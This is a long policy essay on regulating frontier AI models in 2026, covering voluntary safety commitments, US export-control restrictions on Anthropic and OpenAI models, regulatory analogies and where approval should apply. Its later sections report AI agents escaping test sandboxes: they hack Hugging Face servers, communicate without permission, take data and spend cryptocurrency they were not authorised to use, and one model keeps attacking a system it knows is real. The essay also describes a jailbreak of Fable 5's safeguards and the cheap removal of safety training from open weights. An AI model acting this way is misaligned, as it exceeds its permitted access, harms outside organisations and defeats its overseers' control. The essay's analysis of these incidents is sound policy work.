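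OpenAI's exception for reckless competitors works somewhat like this conditional promise. Such promises depend on whether companies can see that their rivals did the safety work, so disclosure laws could strengthen voluntary restraint even if the fines are small. But one company's lapse, or a false rumour of one, could give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

### What outsiders can't see

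Public evidence may undercount the times developers hold a model back, because a model that a company quietly abandons may leave no public trace. Deleted promises can be easier to find. Anthropic, for example, publishes its old policies beside the new ones, so anyone can compare them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the GPT-6.1 release, and the company later confirmed it. If outsiders learned of every deleted promise but only one in five decisions to hold a model back, then three deleted promises and two known cases of restraint would mean three deleted promises and about ten cases of restraint in all.

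Bad conduct is also hard to see. If staff skip one of Larch's tests, or its leaders overrule its safety advisers, the public may never find out. Jackson reports that when OpenAI's agents accessed medical data belonging to the Australian government, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials.

The record is also short. Most of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored appeared after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and OpenAI didn't rate a model Critical until September 2026. The companies' most demanding promises cover situations that have hardly arisen yet. The auditors that developers must hire under the White House's Joint Commitment may see more than the public does, if the companies show them decisions that didn't lead to a release.

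## Can a regulator judge frontier models competently and fairly?

An independent check is useful only if the people doing it can recognise a dangerous model and treat developers alike. In June 2026, the US government restricted the best models of two competing companies within two weeks, when almost no law had been written for that purpose.

### How Washington restricted two developers

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. that Friday to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the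 United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government relied on export controls. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Schneider (2026) says in *Emergency Pod* that it came in a private "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Such letters let the bureau restrict one company's exports without writing a general rule.

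The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, the government shut down a model for something people could already do with other models on the market.

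Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but officials also had some reason to be alarmed. The company had warned Washington about Mythos in April. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, said Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). An official who believed this, and then heard that the public version had a flaw in its safeguards, might reasonably have wanted to act before the weekend. Nationality was still an odd basis for the restriction, which would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working on its safeguards.

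Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers came to doubt the reason for the order. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after going offline.

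OpenAI was asked, not ordered, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that two White House offices had raised concerns about the model. OpenAI's own tests had put it below the Critical level for hacking. On 26 June, the company opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies, by Axios' count. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers and received feedback. Nobody published the criteria for choosing customers.

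CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI announced a general launch for that Thursday. A White House official objected to the phrase in a statement added to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official was legally correct, but the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

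### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials met the June order's deadline for the voluntary framework. They showed it to selected companies at a meeting on 4 August, and the companies there agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

The tests and the score that brings a model into the process are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House chose not to publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right then wrote to ask for the framework's release. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026),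 they argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The framework was still private on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, since developers could train on them and criminals could learn from them. But those reasons don't apply to how long a review takes, which office decides, or what happens after a bad result. A start-up that doesn't know these things can't plan a launch, while a large developer has staff in Washington who can ask.

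The process soon affected testing abroad too. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A US official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". By 11 October the administration had reversed the policy, and developers could again give the British early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the *Telegraph*.

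A developer in autumn 2026 therefore cleared a powerful model by talking to officials, under terms it might have seen but the public hadn't.

### Licensing without rules

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) anticipated much of this. The two law professors published the essay on 26 May, before either restriction. They were writing about President Trump's recent decision to cancel a signing ceremony for the June order with about three hours' notice, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, slow American developers and help China.

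Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. It asked agencies to strengthen the government's own networks and offered developers a voluntary review. Without it, they argued, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case. A White House under pressure would improvise when a dangerous model appeared, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

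Trump signed the order after all a week later. The essay's prediction of improvisation was correct, although it came true with the order already in force. In fairness, agencies had not yet written the framework, but an official who found the voluntary process too slow could always use an export letter. The essay's final argument, that only Congress can provide stability, has held up better than the hopes it expressed for the order. According to Lawfare, Rozenshtein has since joined the staff of Anthropic, which also wants a statute.

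Critics who otherwise disagree have complained that the US government's oversight of frontier models is ad hoc. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026), an article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, described June's decisions as "vibe policymaking". Anthropic objected that the action against it wasn't transparent, fair or grounded in technical facts.

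They agree because the arrangement has the main drawback of a licence without most of its benefits. A company may have to wait for officials, as it would under a licensing law, but it gets no written standard to build towards, no reasoned decision and no ordinary appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

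Officials also treated the two companies differently. Anthropic got a compulsory order after launch, while OpenAI got a request before launch. The difference may only reflect when officials learned of each problem, but both companies had shown their models to the government in advance, and OpenAI had described GPT-5.6 as competitive with Mythos on a key hacking test. A short public explanation of each decision would have settled much of the doubt.

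### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The doubt was greater because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the same government. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026), a designation that treats a supplier as a threat to the security of the systems that rely on it.

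Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

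No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June directive. But the August ruling is the best evidence for the Cato Institute's fear that officials would punish companies that are out of political favour, because a court found that officials had used a security power to do this. The September ruling shows that judges may defer when the government invokes security, so a right of appeal may not help much if the statute leaves "risk" undefined. The majority's reasoning also creates a problem for safety law, because most proposals require developers to keep some control over a model after release so that they can stop misuse, and the court accepted that such control can be a reason to distrust a supplier.

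Politics can help a company as easily as hurt it, and a regulator that makes decisions in response to phone calls will hear most from people with the right contacts. Sacks's call stopped a signing ceremony. Schneider reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped prompt the directive against Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI, so its motives are hard to guess.

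### What $15 million buys

Third Way puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year. If each employee costs $250,000 in salary and overheads, that would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK AI Security Institute has said it has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, roughly six times CAISI's budget. The models it tests mostly come from the United States.

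OpenAI spent 700,000 hours of chip time attacking its own safeguards before the limited launch of GPT-5.6. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or 9% of CAISI's annual budget, for one part of the testing of one model family. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein, counted six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, matching OpenAI's effort on every release would cost about $34 million a year. A regulator doesn't have to repeat all of a developer's tests, but it needs enough money to repeat those whose results it doubts.

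The length of the review matters as much as the budget. The average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. If two models arrived each month, the 90-day reviews that Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss for the draft order would keep six teams busy at once. The 30-day reviews in the final order would need two teams, which a small agency could manage as long as releases didn't bunch together.

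CAISI needs AI companies' consent to access their models. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). After its dispute in June, Anthropic offered officials earlier access, staff to work alongside their testers and a "significant compute allocation". This would help a poorly funded agency test better, but also make it dependent on a company it might need to criticise.

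The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days, according to Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Experts who could earn far more at a developer are unlikely to join an agency with such unstable leadership.

None of this shows that governments can't do the work, since the British institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra found behaviour that OpenAI's own tests had missed. But the United States has so far paid for few testers.

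### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Certification was one of many contributors to that record, along with better engines, training and air traffic control. The same certification system approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

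The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf, because the manufacturer has most of the engineers who understand the aircraft. Boeing had around 1,500 of these delegates, supervised by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House Transportation Committee later published, 39% of the delegates who responded reported undue pressure.

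Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the range of conditions in which MCAS operated. FAA officials therefore approved pilot training without understanding a system that pilots would need to counteract.

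The FAA's failures went beyond delegation. In December 2018, after the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, and dozens of other countries did so before the FAA.

AI regulators would have the same reasons to delegate as the FAA, and a worse shortage of experts. They could copy what Congress did in 2020, when it gave the FAA more power over who may act as a delegate and made it illegal for managers to pressure delegates. They should also want several governments to test the same model, since foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. By that standard, asking developers to keep models from the British was a mistake, even if there were good reasons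 for American testers to go first.

Aviation's certification timetable doesn't suit frontier models. The FAA says a new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify, and a frontier model may be obsolete in four months. Aircraft engineers also know from decades of tests and accidents how metal fatigues and wings stall, while evaluators of Larch have no comparable knowledge of why a language model behaves as it does. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel. Boeing had it certified as an amendment to a design from 1967, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed. A developer could narrow its review in the same way by presenting each new model as a small update.

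### Drugs and the cost of waiting

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. By law, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each rejection restarted the 60-day period. By the time the company withdrew the application, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval and evidence that a drug worked before it could be sold.

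By the late 1980s, the FDA's drug reviews had slowed and often took more than two years. Patients with AIDS protested that they were dying while they waited. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in exchange for target dates for its decisions. The FDA now aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application, or six for an urgent one.

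In a 2005 working paper on the fee law, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that patients had lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit was 2.5 times the highest estimate of the harm. Much of the benefit came from paying for more reviewers, so the findings support a well-funded regulator as much as a fast one.

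The deadlines may have done some damage. Daniel Carpenter, who warned against simply copying approval regulation for AI, found with colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA researchers disputed his data, but the worry is plausible because a reviewer who is running out of time has a reason to leave questions unresolved.

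The FDA's fee system would work well for AI. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a full application. If 24 frontier models a year each paid $4 million, the government would collect $96 million, more than six times CAISI's budget, and the developers already spend far more than this fee on training. The FDA also discusses a trial's design with the company beforehand and then examines the raw data. An AI agency could likewise approve a developer's test plan before the results were known, which would make it harder for the developer to drop a test with embarrassing results.

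The FDA's way of weighing benefits against risks is less suitable. A cancer patient may accept a dangerous drug because the alternative is worse, and the patient bears most of the risk, while much of the harm from an AI model would fall on outsiders. Drug trials can also take years and usually involve the kind of patient who will later take the drug, whereas an attacker looks for situations that an AI model's testers missed.

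### Nuclear power and excessive caution

No radiation accident at a US commercial power reactor is known to have killed anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these reactors and keeps inspectors at every plant. It is also the usual example people give when they warn that a strict regulator can harm an industry.

NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for certification of a new design at the end of 2016. The application ran to about 12,000 pages, and the company says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour. The commission issued its final rule in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another approval and didn't get it until 2025. If AI certification took six years, or even six months, nearly every certificate would apply to a model that its developer no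 longer sold.

Americans built so few reactors partly because of regulation, but also because electricity demand slowed, interest rates rose, and builders made expensive mistakes. But the commission had a lopsided incentive, because people would blame it for an accident and hardly anyone would blame it for coal smoke. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a licence took two years longer than necessary and coal filled the gap, about 400 people would die, and the regulator's records would not include their deaths.

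An AI regulator could have the same incentive if the public blamed it for every attack that used an approved model. Graded rules would limit the harm by sending few models to full review. The incentive could also reverse if officials cared most about staying ahead of China, because they would then face more blame for a delay than for a risk that might not appear until the next administration.

Some practices from nuclear regulation are worth copying. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves resident inspectors to a new site after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Evaluators who work inside AI companies would probably need a much shorter limit, because few companies would employ or host them. Congress also split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency was both promoting and regulating reactors. CAISI could face a similar conflict,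 because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies sell their products.

The comparison with nuclear reactors fails because a developer can copy a model to another country in hours and change it every week. A reactor stays on a fenced site for decades, and an inspector can count its fuel.

### Capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. It usually happens because officials depend on the companies for information, hope to work for them one day, and hear from them far more often than from anyone else. Bribery is rare. Lyons's point that established firms often welcome regulation goes back to a similar argument made by the economist George Stigler in 1971.

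Boeing's delegates show how relying on a company's expertise weakens a regulator. Keeping the August framework secret adds to the risk, because the people most likely to spot any unfair advantage for incumbents couldn't read it.

Companies can influence improvised decisions like those of June at least as easily as they can influence a regulator's. Capture is therefore a weak reason to have no regulator, although opponents of approval usually treat it as one. Any power to hold back a model should instead come with rules that make favours visible.

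### Criteria, deadlines, appeals and evaluators

Published criteria would have helped most in June. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed rating each method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability, since cheaper models did the same work. An official who wanted to shut Fable 5 down anyway would have had to explain why. Developers shouldn't write the scale alone, but some scale is necessary. If Anthropic is right that no company can make a model immune to every bypass, a rule against any bypass would ban every model.

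A deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides. But if a model can go on sale once the deadline passes, as drugs could in 1960, an understaffed agency approves models by default. Congress could let the agency extend a 30-day review once, by perhaps 15 days, if it named the unanswered question in writing. Carpenter's findings suggest giving the agency enough staff that it rarely needs the extension.

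Appeals have to be fast. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, less time than many courts take to schedule a hearing. Some of the evidence will also be secret. The United States already has a court that hears secret evidence on surveillance, and Congress could create a small panel of judges and technical experts with security clearances to review AI decisions within ten days. The panel could publish its reasoning without revealing how the attack works. The supply-chain rulings suggest that the statute should specify how much proof judges must demand, since they may otherwise accept a security claim without testing it.

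Accredited private evaluators could supply staff that the government lacks, but Boeing's experience shows that somebody has to check their work. Suppose the agency secretly repeats one evaluation in five, chosen at random, and always detects bad work when it does. An evaluator that passes five bad models has a 67% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Losing accreditation would end its business, so leniency would be a serious risk. The checks would still require a government team able to find what the evaluator missed.

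Fixed terms for the agency's leaders would make it harder to remove a director after four days, but they aren't a complete protection. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and President Trump still dismissed one in June 2025. Publishing the reasons for decisions may therefore protect developers better than formal independence does, because even an official the president can fire at will finds it harder to favour a company when competitors can read the decision and compare it with the ones they received.

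## Is public release the right point of control?

A regulator that acts only at release may act too late, because the developer may already have used the model for months. A foreign developer may never ask for a certificate, and a certified model can change considerably within weeks.

### Damage from models that nobody could buy

OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July's Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring its models' hacking ability and had reduced their usual safeguards. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform.

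Agents had been communicating without permission since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

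Anthropic and its testing partner had wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet connection, and had told the models so. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is only partly convincing, because although the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and continued its attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

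The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The tests were too different for a fair comparison, but a low rate in one test environment is poor evidence about the rate in another.

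Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October, most of which the company had discovered or disclosed months after they happened. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no authority to use. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an episode that OpenAI admitted it hadn't disclosed publicly, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki.

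### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, even though it affected another company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's November lawsuit relies instead on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. The state wants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 known incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe about $200,000, so a court order to change its practices would matter much more than the penalty.

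The European Commission can impose much larger fines, but it first has to show that the AI Act applies. In October it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

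Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The companies can reasonably argue that the Act exempts research and testing before sale. That exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase to mean trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which fits a planned hospital trial much better than an accidental break-in.

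The Commission can reply that Article 55 also covers risks from development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess those risks. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face hack, and it had announced the model's general launch for the same week, so it would struggle to argue that the model was still only a research project. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes the Act's exception for scientific research from its exception for research aimed at a product, and a company that sells AI would find the scientific research exception hard to use.

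The timing may help the companies, because the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August, after these incidents. If the exemption protects them, lawmakers could narrow it for the most capable models. If it doesn't, the EU already has some power over models that nobody outside the company can use.

### Stronger models kept inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and internal tests had shown that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was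 also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use.

The sources were unnamed, but it is publicly known that an unreleased Claude model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A certificate required only at release could push the models that fail into internal use, where they would have the least outside supervision. Suppose a company's model fails its test. The company can't sell it, but can still have thousands of copies write software and help train a successor. It has also lost the revenue it expected from customers, so it has more reason to use the model internally. The company would then have a tool that hospitals and competitors lacked.

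The SAFE draft and AB 1 would require a check before internal use. Evaluators have to run a model to check it, though, so the check can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Most of the known break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI's agents first communicated without permission during training.

Regulators could deal with this by inspecting the test environment before anyone runs a model in it. American laboratories must register with the government before they work with the most dangerous pathogens, and inspectors check their containment. An AI inspector could similarly confirm that test machines have no internet connection, that someone monitors the runs, and that staff can stop them quickly. Such an inspection might well have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests.

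Inspecting environments would also take less time than certifying every experimental model. If a developer trained 30 experimental models a year and each evaluation took 20 business days, one team would need 600 business days, or more than two years. Inspecting two shared environments for 20 business days each would take 40 business days. However, OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw, which an inspector could easily have missed.

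Outside reviewers would need more independence than they have had so far. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, says that the reviewers relied only on that report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a legal check shouldn't depend on the company's restraint. An inspector would need access to the records of test runs, since both companies discovered some of their incidents months late.

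### Why nobody can recall open weights

For open-weight models, release is the last moment when a regulator can do much. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer that hosts a model itself can monitor use, limit requests, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy.

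The original safety test also becomes less informative, because people can retrain the model and publish their own versions. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, doing the same to Larch would cost under $3,000.

Open weights also have large benefits. They let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and let outside researchers examine a model closely. During the July attack, safeguards on an AI lab's model hindered Hugging Face staff who were trying to use it for defense. Fortune (2026) reports that they used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. This is a strong argument against banning open weights. A developer could offer verified defenders a less restricted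 version of a closed model, but to help during an attack, it would have to approve them within hours.

### What a six-month lead is worth

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones, though the exact lag is uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models took about three months on average to catch up. That estimate is over a year old and compared benchmark scores, which may not capture hacking ability. Comparisons between public models also understate the lag if companies keep their best models private. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that open-source models would "soon" have abilities comparable to those of the models behind the Hugging Face hack.

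Suppose the lag is six months. Larch goes on sale in January with certified safeguards, and in July a foreign company publishes an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. Until July, a criminal who wants that ability has to get past Larch's safeguards or steal the model. Afterwards, the criminal can download the other model and remove its safeguards. The national certificate provides about six months of protection against this kind of misuse. After that, it can still help prevent Larch from attacking something on its own.

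A six-month lag could be very valuable if people use it to build defences. If hospitals fixed 15% of their remaining software flaws each month, 38% of the original flaws would still be open when the foreign model arrived (0.85⁶). If they fixed 30% a month, only 12% would be. With a three-month lag, 61% would remain at the slower rate and 34% at the faster one. Money for patching could therefore do as much good as a stricter test.

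The review also shortens the lead if the foreign developer keeps to its own schedule. If Larch is ready on 1 January but its review takes two months, the hospitals have only four months to use it before attackers get an equally capable model. Giving defenders access during the review would recover most of that time.

### Keeping uncertified models out of the market

A country can't stop foreigners from publishing weights, but it can bar domestic companies from selling or hosting uncertified models or building products on them. Banks, hospitals and cloud providers would mostly obey, and foreign developers that wanted those customers would have a reason to submit their models for testing. That incentive would be weaker for a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them.

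A criminal gang could easily get around a market-access rule by renting chips abroad. Storing Larch's trillion weights at one byte each takes about 1,000 gigabytes, which would fit on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though running the model would take some more memory. At $2 per chip per hour, the 13 chips would cost $26 an hour, or about $19,000 a month. A company in Hugging Face's position, however, would lose its open model unless somebody had paid to certify it. The rule could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers, so it should include an exception for security work.

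Toh and Jain would regulate who may use a model as well as what it can do. They propose open access to less capable models for learning and registration for many research models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and the weights of those models would not be public. National AI safety institutes would assign models to these tiers, and an international body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols. The plan's main weakness is that a model still works if its developer ignores the access tier, whereas companies have to follow internet protocols for their products to communicate.

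### Recognising other countries' certificates

International agreement would reduce the number of places from which an uncertified model could come. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's aircraft airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet international minimum standards. An AI agreement could work the same way. If five countries reviewed Larch one after another and each took two months, the last would finish after ten months. With mutual recognition, a single two-month review would be enough. Mutual recognition would also reduce the fear, expressed by Britain, that a country with its own testing law would lose access to the best models.

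If countries recognize each other's certificates, a developer could choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose two countries each detect 90% of dangerous models and a third detects 60%. If any one certificate is valid everywhere, a developer with something to hide will go to the third country, where 40% of dangerous models pass. If all three tested every model and their mistakes were independent, only 0.4% of dangerous models would pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4). A good compromise might be for countries to share test results but make their own decisions. An agreement could also require a second country to repeat some of the tests on the most capable models.

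Countries would first need results they could compare. Qiao and colleagues call for coordinated evaluations whose evidence other countries can interpret and review. They also want dangerous capabilities tested before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Contributors to their report include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which suggests that some Chinese developers are willing to discuss common tests. Their participation doesn't commit any of those companies, or the Chinese government, to accepting the test results.

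Secrecy is another obstacle to mutual recognition. The American government keeps its hacking tests classified, and China's existing approval process mostly checks content, so a certificate from either country would give another government little evidence that Larch can't help someone attack a power grid. Starting with allies therefore seems more realistic, but a group without China would leave out the developers of the best open-weight models.

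### When a certified model changes

A customer can make Larch much more dangerous without altering its weights. Toh and Jain grade a system's autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 1, Larch uses a tool while a person confirms what it does. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. A customer could move Larch from level 1 to level 3 in an afternoon by connecting it to new software and removing the confirmation step. A certificate based on tests at level 1 would be weak evidence about its behaviour at level 3.

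The number of copies working together matters too. OpenAI found that its agents had pooled their work and gained abilities beyond those of any single agent. An evaluator who tested each agent separately would probably have missed this. A useful certificate should therefore specify which tools Larch may use, what it may do without asking permission, and how many copies may work together.

Further training by the developer can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI found that a model's attempts to cheat by probing forbidden parts of the test system became more common during a single training run. A developer that is only trying to improve the model's programming may not notice such a change.

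The proposed remedy is to certify the model again after a significant change. Aviation regulators distinguish minor design changes, which have no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength and reliability, from major ones. Nobody has a comparable list of characteristics for language models, because brief training can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to the training.

Certifying every update would take too long. If Larch's maker updated it every week and each evaluation took 20 business days, the evaluations would require 1,040 business days of work a year, enough to keep about four teams busy with one product. The company might also delay an urgent security fix to avoid a new review.

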